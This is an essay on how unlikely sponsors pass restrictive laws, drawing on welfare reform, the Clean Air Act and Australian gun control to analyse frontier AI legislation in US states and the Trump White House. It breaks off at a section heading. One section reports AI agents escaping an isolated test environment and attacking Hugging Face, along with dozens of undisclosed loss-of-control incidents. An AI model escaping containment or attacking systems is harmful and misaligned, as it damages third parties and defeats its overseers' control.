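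The test of belief is harder to judge, because most voters already thought welfare needed reform and Clinton didn't have to persuade them. His support mattered more to Democratic legislators, many of whom had opposed a similar bill two weeks earlier. Edelman's account suggests that they acted out of loyalty and for political cover, not because they had changed their minds. Early results helped Clinton's case. Critics had predicted that the law would push about a million children into poverty, but child poverty fell from 20.5 per cent in 1996 to 16.2 per cent in 2000, though much of the fall was due to a booming economy and larger tax credits for low-paid workers.

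The law was enforced more strictly against families than against states. States cut off mothers who missed appointments or reached their time limit. The states' own requirement, to move half of welfare parents into work, was weaker than it looked from the start. The Texas Observer (1996) quoted a *New York Times* editorial which calculated that the bill's wording exempted 43 states from it. The law also let a state lower its target by one percentage point for every point its caseload had fallen since 1995. A state that had cut its rolls by 45 per cent needed only 5 per cent of the remaining families in work, and by the early 2000s many states had targets at or near zero. Congress tightened the rule in 2006 and again in 2023. Some states spent the grant on projects that had little to do with poverty, and officials in Mississippi put about $5 million of it towards a university volleyball stadium.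 AI companies would be more like the states than the families, since they have lawyers and lobbyists and would help write the rules that bind them.

The law's central change, ending the guarantee of cash aid, has lasted under four later presidents, two from each party. *The Texas Observer* asked in August 1996 what leverage Clinton had left to fix the parts he disliked. He had enough to get Congress in 1997 to restore disability benefits to many of the legal immigrants who had been in the country when he signed, and later laws restored some food stamps. Since 2010 Congress has mostly kept the programme going through short extensions. It came closest to reversing the law in 2021, when it gave almost all families with children a monthly payment with no work requirement. It let the payments lapse after six months.

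The cash welfare programme has shrunk without being repealed. The grant is still about $16.5 billion, so inflation has cut its value roughly in half, and the number of people receiving cash has fallen from more than 12 million in 1996 to around 2 million. An AI law could also weaken if nobody updates its dollar cap on fines or a computing threshold that developers learn to stay under, even if no later Congress votes against it.

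## Clean air in 1970 and Australian gun control in 1996

Carter and Clinton each cut back something their own party had built, whereas a Republican president who restricted frontier AI would be putting new duties on an industry whose investors support him. Conservative leaders have occasionally done this. Richard Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut the pollution from new cars by 90 per cent. John Howard, Australia's prime minister, banned rapid-fire guns in 1996 although many of the farmers and hunters who owned them had voted for him. In both cases the public already believed there was a problem. Nixon was competing with a Democrat for credit on a popular issue, and Howard used a crisis to overrule his own supporters with the opposition's help.

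### Nixon and Muskie bid for the environment

Pollution barely featured in the presidential campaign of 1968. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, in early 1969 did a lot to change that, and nearly one American in ten took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. The Democrat with the most to gain from this public concern was Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who ran the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution. According to Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, Lyndon Johnson, then leader of the Senate Democrats, had put Muskie on the parent committee as a punishment. By 1970 polls showed Muskie running about level with Nixon for the 1972 election.

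Nixon wanted a clean-up that didn't hurt the economy, and he told his staff not to try to "out-clean" Muskie. But in February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point programme that went further on air pollution than the bills Congress was considering. Until then the states had set their own air standards, and Nixon proposed national ones. Muskie had warned in 1968 against "the straitjacket of Federal standards". A Republican on his committee now asked whether he meant to reject this proposal, as he had rejected everything else Nixon wanted. Muskie came to accept national standards, partly because a standard based on health made little sense if it protected people in one state better than people in another.

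Muskie was also under attack from the left. In May 1970 a team working for Ralph Nader blamed him for the weak air pollution law of 1967. He then dropped from his bill any test of whether companies could afford the standards or already had the technology to meet them.

Daniels and colleagues call this an arms race, and they cite earlier scholars who called it a "politicians' dilemma", in which the law ended up stricter than either man would have preferred. To see how that can happen, suppose two rivals can each back a moderate bill or a strict one, and the strict bill passes if either of them backs it. Each privately values the moderate law 2 points more than the strict one. Voters also give 6 points of credit to whoever backs the stricter bill, or split the credit if both back the same one.

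| One rival's total | Other backs the moderate bill | Other backs the strict bill |
|---|---|---|
| He backs the moderate bill | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 |
| He backs the strict bill | 6 | 3 |

Each man is better off backing the strict bill whatever the other does, so both back it and get 3, although they would have got 5 each by staying moderate. If voters care less and the credit is worth only 2, two moderates get 3 each and a man who backs the strict bill alone gets 2, so neither has a reason to switch. The mechanism therefore works only on issues where voters heavily reward toughness. It doesn't depend on voters learning anything from an unlikely sponsor, because they have already made up their minds.

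In May 1971 a private White House poll found that 77 per cent of Americans would close a factory that kept breaking pollution laws. The largest group, 45 per cent, would close polluting plants even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. That finding is much more useful to a politician than the 91 per cent support for "guardrails" on AI, because the question specified a downside.

### Why the carmakers lost

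The Act's best-known clause limited car emissions. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, 1975 models could emit no more than a tenth of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons allowed from 1970 models, and 1976 models had to cut nitrogen oxides by a similar proportion. The Nixon administration had been aiming for reductions on that scale by about 1980.

The carmakers told Congress that they could not meet the proposed emissions limits, and the devices they needed did not yet exist. But Senator Edmund Muskie had stopped believing them. In 1969 they had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. William Ruckelshaus, whom Nixon chose as the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled that Muskie thought they had also lied to him about complying voluntarily with an earlier law. After meeting the heads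 of the four big American manufacturers, Muskie said he could see why the Japanese were beating them.

The House passed a bill close to Nixon's in June 1970 with a single vote against, and the Senate passed Muskie's much tougher one unanimously in September. Members of both chambers then had to agree on one text. A White House aide, John Whitaker, advised against openly trying to soften the Senate bill, because Nixon would look "too soft on pollution". Other aides tried to slow the talks until after the November elections, hoping to gain more room to manoeuvre or to kill the bill. The House negotiators accepted the Senate's 1975 deadline just before the elections, but one of Muskie's staff remembered that afterwards none of them could quite recall doing so. Nixon's health secretary lobbied the House side to drop both the deadline and a clause that let private citizens sue to enforce the law.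 Muskie held out, and both stayed in the final text.

Nixon considered vetoing the Clean Air Act. Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) reports that his aides persuaded him to sign it and seek changes later. He signed it on 31 December 1970 without Muskie in the room. Muskie said nobody had told him the signing was that day, according to Hagerty's *Fifty years ago, the government decided to clean up car exhaust*.

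### How Congress overrode Nixon on clean water

Two years later Muskie sent Nixon a second big pollution bill, the Clean Water Act. It required a federal permit for anyone discharging waste into a river or lake through a pipe, and it offered cities $18 billion over three years to build sewage works, compared with the $6 billion Nixon had proposed. The House approved the final text 366–11 and the Senate 74–0. Nixon supported the bill's aim but vetoed it on 17 October 1972 because of its cost. By the end of the next day the Senate had overridden him by 52–12 and the House by 247–23. Most of the Republicans who voted supported the override.

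Overriding the veto took two-thirds of those voting, or 43 senators and 180 representatives, and neither vote was close. Federal money probably explains a good part of the margin. Nearly every member represented a town that needed a sewage plant, and the bill raised the federal share of the cost to 75 per cent. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older, heavily developed states gained from these subsidies and, in the case of air, from imposing minimum standards on less developed competitors. The timing also helped, because members were three weeks from an election and almost all had voted for the same bill a fortnight before. Voting to sustain the veto meant explaining a change of mind, and Nixon gained only twelve votes in each chamber.

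The veto did Nixon no visible harm, since he won 49 states that November. He had warned Congress that he would hold spending down if it overrode him, and when it did, he told the EPA to release only $5 billion of the $11 billion due in the first two years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975, after he had left office, that he had no power to do so.

Clinton's veto of the separate welfare bill was safe from an override because the bill had passed with far less than two-thirds of the vote. An AI bill that Trump vetoed would probably resemble the welfare bill more than the clean water bill, because a duty to test models brings no particular benefit to a member's district. Its sponsors could add a provision that does, but it would have to be popular enough for Republicans to defy Trump over it.

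### Howard's twelve days

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. John Howard had been prime minister for less than two months. He led the Coalition, a permanent alliance between his own Liberal Party, Australia's main conservative party, and the rural National Party.

Howard's government could not ban guns itself, because under the constitution it controlled imports while the states and territories controlled ownership. Bob Hawke, a Labor prime minister, had tried to get a national agreement in 1987 after two mass shootings in Melbourne, but the conservative governments of Queensland and Tasmania refused. Barrie Unsworth, then premier of New South Wales, said it would take a massacre in Tasmania to get reform.

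Australian governments acted very quickly after the Port Arthur shooting, according to *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control* (Alpers and Ghazarian, 2019). Howard said the day after the shooting that he wanted a ban. Daryl Smeaton, an official who had spent years on a working party drafting uniform laws for Labor ministers, turned the draft into a proposal in a day and a half. The cabinet approved it about a week after the shooting. On 10 May, twelve days after the shooting, the police ministers of every state and territory accepted what became the National Firearms Agreement.

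The agreement banned self-loading rifles and shotguns, which reload themselves after each shot, and pump-action shotguns, with narrow exceptions for people such as farmers and professional pest controllers. Every gun had to be registered. An owner needed a licence and a "genuine reason" for each gun, and self-defence did not count as one.

The government bought the banned guns from their owners. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) put the total at about 640,000 guns and the compensation at A$304 million. Howard funded the scheme by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax for public health insurance, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The auditors also found some waste. Officials had wrongly told the states that the federal government would pay for weapons that were already illegal, and the Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon.

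Howard was ready to threaten reluctant states with a national referendum to take away their power over guns, and with public approval at 90 to 95 per cent he expected to win. In the parliamentary debate recorded in *Howard Proposes Tighter Gun Control Laws And Gun Buy-Back Program* (1996), the Labor leader, Kim Beazley, supported the proposals and said that if the states would not agree on the detail, the federal government should not hesitate to take on the job itself.

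### The revolt in the country

Howard called himself "a fervent opponent of regulation" in the same debate. The worst anger came from his own side. In an article reproduced by the BMJ, he later wrote that lifelong supporters felt "bewildered and betrayed". Protesters hanged an effigy of Tim Fischer, the National Party leader, and Howard wore a bulletproof vest to address one rural meeting. Police estimated that 60,000 people attended a rally in Melbourne.

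Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory then tried to reopen the deal. They wanted owners to be able to keep pump-action shotguns if the magazines were "crimped", or pinched, to hold fewer rounds. Ministers sent the idea to army armourers, who found that someone with a special tool could undo the crimp, and the government rejected it, according to cabinet papers described in *How Howard fast-tracked the NFA* by the SSAA, the country's main shooting association. Howard threatened the referendum again in July, and all three governments gave in within about a week, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Gun Law Rebels Cave In to Howard* (1996).

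Conservatives who had backed the gun laws lost ground in 1998. Pauline Hanson, whom the Liberals had dropped as a candidate, had founded One Nation, whose promises included "reasonable access" to guns for self-defence. The party took nearly 23 per cent of the vote and 11 seats at the Queensland state election in June, and the state's conservative premier, Rob Borbidge, who had backed Howard on guns, lost office. Howard won the federal election in October, but the Coalition, which was also campaigning for an unpopular sales tax, fell from 94 seats to 80. He called the gun laws a subsidiary but quite important reason for One Nation's rise. Germany's Social Democrats similarly lost support when angry voters could turn to the Left party.

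### Votes and belief

The clean air bill passed almost unanimously because few members wanted to face voters after opposing it. Howard needed the votes of eight state and territory governments, and conservatives ran seven of them. Hawke had failed to win over conservative governments, which suggests that being a conservative helped Howard. But by 29 April, before Howard had put any pressure on it, Tasmania's Liberal government had agreed with Labor and the Greens to ban military-style guns, so the massacre must account for much of the difference between Hawke's result and Howard's.

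The two cases suggest different openings for restricting frontier AI. Competition for credit works best under divided government, when the president and Congress can each try to look tougher than the other. The United States will have divided government from January 2027, but President Trump doesn't want the credit. In 1970 Nixon was preparing for re-election, and the main author of the Clean Air Act was the Democrat he seemed most likely to face. Trump can't run again, so the competition is more likely to start among the candidates for 2028.

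Howard's route requires a disaster and an opposition that would rather pass the law than exploit the government's divisions over it. Labor could have let the Coalition split. Congressional Democrats would face the same temptation if Trump turned against his allies in the AI industry after an accident. Two other conditions are easier to arrange beforehand. Howard's officials already had a finished plan, and his government compensated the people who lost out under it.

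Neither Nixon's support for clean air laws nor Howard's for gun control did much to change anyone's beliefs. Most Americans already wanted cleaner air, and Nixon's own views had not changed. In April 1971 he told Henry Ford II in private that environmentalists wanted people to live like animals. Howard seems closer to the unlikely sponsor in Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum game, because he asked for new laws while saying how much he disliked them. His allies led the opposition anyway. He had said in June 1995 that he wanted to limit the carrying of guns, so rural voters could reasonably think he was using the Port Arthur massacre to do what he had always wanted. A sceptic who had already called for limits on AI would have the same difficulty after an accident.

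### Enforcement and durability

Carmakers missed the deadlines in the Clean Air Act by years. Ruckelshaus refused them the one-year extension the law allowed. A federal appeals court ordered him to reconsider, and he granted it in 1973. Congress added another year in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the EPA added a third in 1975. In 1977 Congress moved the full cut in hydrocarbons to the 1980 models and the cut in carbon monoxide to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. The original target for nitrogen oxides took effect only in the mid-1990s, after the first President Bush signed new amendments.

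One reason the deadlines gave way is that the penalty was too large to enforce. A manufacturer could owe up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, when a new car cost about $3,500. Enforcing that would have shut down Detroit's carmakers, and everybody knew it. Illinois has the opposite problem with its AI law, whose largest fine is trivial for a leading developer. The deadlines still brought results. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car, and by 1981 manufacturers were making two of the three cuts they had called impossible. A law that required AI developers to prove a model safe by methods nobody has yet invented would be a similar gamble.

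Muskie's staff expected officials to avoid hard decisions, so they replaced "may" with "shall" wherever they could and removed adverbs such as "significantly", which lawyers could argue about. The clause on private lawsuits came from the same worry, because it let people sue to make the agency perform its duties. Nixon's appointees at the EPA enforced the law fairly seriously, and they could tell angry companies that the law gave them no choice. The Act's framework is still in force after more than fifty years.

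Australian police enforced the gun ban against Howard's own voters. Alpers and Ghazarian report no mass public shootings in the following twenty years, compared with 14 mass shootings in the fifteen years before. Gun deaths also fell by more than half, but they had already been falling, and a 2016 study that Alpers co-wrote concluded that nobody could tell how much of the change was due to the law.

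Every state and territory has loosened some of the agreement's rules. The "genuine reason" test unintentionally made this easier, because for many city dwellers the only reason that qualifies is membership of a shooting club. The shooting association has grown from 50,000 members in 1996 to close to 200,000, many of whom are legally required to pay a club fee, and it spends part of its income campaigning against the agreement. An AI law that made developers pay for outside audits might have the opposite effect, by creating an auditing industry with a reason to defend the law.

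Some of the 1996 promises were not kept on time. The states did not agree to build a single national register until December 2023, and work began the following July, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Progressing delivery of the National Firearms Register Program*. A minister told parliament that by January 2026 Australians owned more guns than before Port Arthur, according to The Star's *Australia parliament votes on tighter gun controls after Bondi shooting* (2026).

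He was speaking five weeks after a shooting killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The prime minister this time was from Labor, Anthony Albanese, which allows a rough comparison with 1996. Parliament passed a new buyback on 20 January, but the Coalition opposed it, and Labor needed the Greens to pass it in the Senate, according to Arab News' *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting* (2026). Queensland's conservative premier refused to take part. But in August all eight state and territory leaders signed an updated agreement, which limits gun licences to citizens and bans 3D-printed guns. Xinhua's *Australian leaders sign agreement to strengthen gun laws* (2026) reported that only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had agreed to the buyback.

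Party only partly explains why some governments held out. Western Australia, which has a Labor government, had not joined either, and money mattered to some holdouts. The capital territory held back while it argued about funding, then settled for a federal share of 75 per cent of the buyback costs, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). In 1996 Howard's government paid the compensation in full.

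## State AI laws in California, New York and Republican states

In the United States, the states have moved first on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding restrictions, all under Democratic governors. The Trump administration wants to cancel such laws and has talked Republican legislators out of copying them. In Australia, by contrast, a conservative prime minister had to push reluctant states into gun control.

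### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and models adapted from them for $10 million or more. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers.

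The bill would have let the attorney general seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest model that met the main threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

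OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. Elon Musk backed it although he owned an AI company. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill by roughly three to one in each house, but it has not overridden a governor's veto since about 1980, so Newsom's veto was final.

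Newsom's stated objection to the bill, that it ignored small but dangerous models, probably wasn't what decided his veto. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, keeps the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. Legislators also dropped a provision in an early draft that would have let the attorney general ask the legislature to add smaller developers.

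### What changed in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned a report from a panel of academics. The report, published in June 2025, recommended publishing safety practices, using outside evaluators and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener built his new bill around the first recommendation. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can fine it for breaking that framework. Each company therefore writes the standard that the state holds it to, and can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

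Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving officials the means to check what the companies say about them. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later legislation. But legislators cut back the means of checking as the bill advanced. They added mandatory outside evaluations in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

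| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
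| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force from | – | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Newsom was the most important person to switch sides. Anthropic, which had sent a hedged letter about SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed SB 53 outright. Meta and OpenAI had fought SB 1047 but spoke politely of SB 53 once it was law. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who went on to work in Trump's White House, sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's panel, now works at Anthropic. People who already suspect the industry of writing its own rules will notice these hires.

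Newsom is a former mayor of San Francisco, and the technology industry supplies much of his state's income tax. If any Democrat could persuade sceptics that an AI law was necessary and not just the party's habit of regulating, it would be someone like him. But in the referendum game, a sponsor's support is informative only if he would have withheld it had there been no danger. SB 53 required the leading developers to do roughly what most of them had promised at Seoul, so Newsom could have signed it whether or not he thought AI had become more dangerous. Signing SB 1047 would have been much better evidence that he did.

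SB 53's weaker duties explain its enactment better than the veto of SB 1047 does. Two other states have enacted laws much like SB 53 under governors with no particular ties to Silicon Valley, while no state has enacted anything like SB 1047. The veto did help by showing Wiener what the governor would sign, as Clinton's vetoes of welfare bills did for Congress.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York softened the RAISE Act in the same way, but within a few months and without a veto. Two Democrats, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered distilled models, small models trained on the output of larger ones, because the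 Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable one that January.

In December 2025, about a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it the next year. The agreed changes replaced much of the bill with California's wording, removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines by 90%. But the final text covers models that escape their developer's control, which earlier versions did not, and it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is far shorter than California's.

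Hochul's timing defied Trump, but the amendments gave the industry most of what it wanted. New York has been slow to staff the new office that will administer the law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Hochul also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" rule then, so the shutdown requirement that failed in California may return. On 10 November the office opened a website where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so voters will have to rely on what officials tell them about the reports.

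### California after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

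Bonta relied on two much older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both OpenAI entities in the suit, they would owe $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. The greater threat to OpenAI is probably a court order to change how it develops and tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides mainly for fines.

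California has also begun to restore provisions it removed from SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a state-recognised system of independent AI auditors. On 7 December legislators introduced several stronger bills. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1, co-written by the Assembly's speaker, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that a developer may spend on AI research and let the government set how fast capabilities advance. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports another proposal, which would station independent auditors inside the companies.

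SB 27 and SB 11 are far more severe than anything a state has enacted, and their sponsors are Democrats, whom people expect to propose such bills. Cukierman and Tommasi's models suggest that the expected sponsors should struggle to make changes this large unless voters already think a real danger is likely. The Hugging Face attack may have moved voters some way towards that view. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide on the bills.

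### Utah, Florida and Texas

Some Republicans wrote bills that resembled the Democrats' laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who used to manage sales at Google, sponsored HB 286 in 2026. The bill used the same thresholds as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and write child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it unanimously.

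On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no further reason. The House majority leader then set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The speaker said he understood the administration's concerns.

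The memo showed Republican legislators that supporting the bill would hurt their standing with Trump. It contained no evidence about AI, so it is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about the danger. Loyalty kept the bill's supporters in Utah quiet, as it had kept critics of the welfare law quiet when Clinton signed it.

Fifty Republican state lawmakers protested to Trump in March, writing that state efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). His bill did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June. He won 69.5 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), although one local primary is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. By September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was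 asking Congress for whistleblower protection and compulsory safety reports, while Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX", according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026).

The White House also called legislators in other states. Republican bills in Nebraska and Tennessee began as transparency bills modeled on California's law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both were narrowed to cover only chatbots after officials called. Ken Yager, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, told a committee that his amendment resulted from a call that morning, and that the bill no longer regulated anyone "simply because they are a frontier developer".

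Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, promoted an "AI Bill of Rights". It dealt mainly with chatbots and would have given parents control over their children's use of them and everyone a right to know when they were talking to a machine. The state Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it to the floor and said he shared the White House's position. DeSantis called a special session in April, and Perez refused again. The White House's position doesn't fully explain his refusals, since the two men had long been at odds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026).

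Of the three states, only Texas enacted its bill, in 2025, before the White House began intervening. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed wide duties for companies whose AI systems make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mostly bans intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the offender 60 days to fix the violation. It imposes no special duties on frontier developers. The Texas legislature holds no regular session in even-numbered years, so the White House had no comparable bill to fight there in 2026.

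### The ten-year ban and the December order

The administration turned to individual states because Congress had refused to block state AI laws across the country. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, and the bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, argued for the ban. It said that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in four months, mostly in the states, and that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. It also argued that no state should regulate frontier models beyond its own borders, because that interferes with interstate commerce.

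Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban on state AI laws to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican opposition. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices, and she worried that the ban would block laws like it and laws that protect children. She and Cruz agreed on a shorter ban with exceptions, but she abandoned the deal within about a day. Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson also opposed the ban, and 17 Republican governors had written against it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

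That margin exaggerates support for state regulation. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost. The Republicans who opposed it had spoken mostly about children, artists and states' rights, and few had mentioned the dangers of frontier models. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a ban through the annual defence bill, but failed.

Besides the task force to sue states and the threat to their funds, Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The only state law it named was Colorado's, on discrimination by AI systems. It suggested that a future federal law should not override state rules on child safety. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that the White House opposed Utah's bill two months later, even though the bill was partly about protecting children.

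The order gave the task force no new grounds for a lawsuit. The task force can still make the constitutional arguments open to any developer, or claim that a state law conflicts with federal law, but there is little federal law on frontier AI. By November 2026 it had stopped neither state's law. SB 53 was in force, and New York was registering developers.

### What states can enforce and what Washington can undo

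Democratic legislatures have the votes to pass frontier AI bills. Governors have been the main obstacle there, but each accepted a bill once its requirements were mild enough. In Republican states, bills have enough support to pass committee and sometimes a whole chamber, but a single legislative leader who wants to stay on good terms with Trump can block them.

The Republican sponsors were more believable than the Democratic ones, because a Republican who defies his own president over an AI bill has less to gain from feigning concern than a Californian Democrat does. Conservative opinion has moved a little towards the Republican sponsors. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. But Fiefia and DeSantis argued mostly from harm to children, so voters learned little from them about whether a model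 could help someone build a weapon.

A state can enforce its rules on any company that does business in the state, even one based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A requirement to publish a safety framework is even easier to defend on those grounds, but it may conflict with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that California probably couldn't make social media companies report on their moderation policies. Rules such as SB 27's are harder to enforce outside the state. Most leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, but they can train models in data centres elsewhere and could move their researchers. Chinese developers that give their models away would have few assets in California from which to collect fines.

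Congress can override all three laws with one ordinary statute. It has failed to do so several times, and from January 2027 any attempt will need Democratic votes. A bipartisan House bill would bar states from imposing duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Older and more general laws are harder to override. The ban proposed in 2025 made an exception for laws that apply to AI in the same way as to anything else, so a suit such as Bonta's might have survived it.

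## The Trump White House and frontier AI in 2026

In February 2026 the White House pressed Utah Republicans to drop a transparency bill. By early May it was considering whether to review powerful AI models before companies released them. Trump came closer then to imposing national restrictions on frontier AI than any other unlikely sponsor has. The shift produced one binding restriction, which applied to a single company and lasted 18 days.

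### From repeal to the turn

Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, but not to wait for approval. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finalized it when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

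Trump's officials kept opposing regulation over the next year. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up to test models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him complaining at the time that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, included a promise to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026), and the order against state laws came in December.

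In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, wrote that Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus". She wrote that the policy also changed because other countries had begun to write their own rules and David Sacks had lost his job as Trump's AI adviser in March.

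On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an order that might create "a formal government review process" for new models. The next day CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated both to fit Trump's policies. The agreements now covered most of the leading American laboratories, but they were voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

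Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and several companies had planned to send executives, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks evidently kept his influence after losing his post.

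### The order of 2 June

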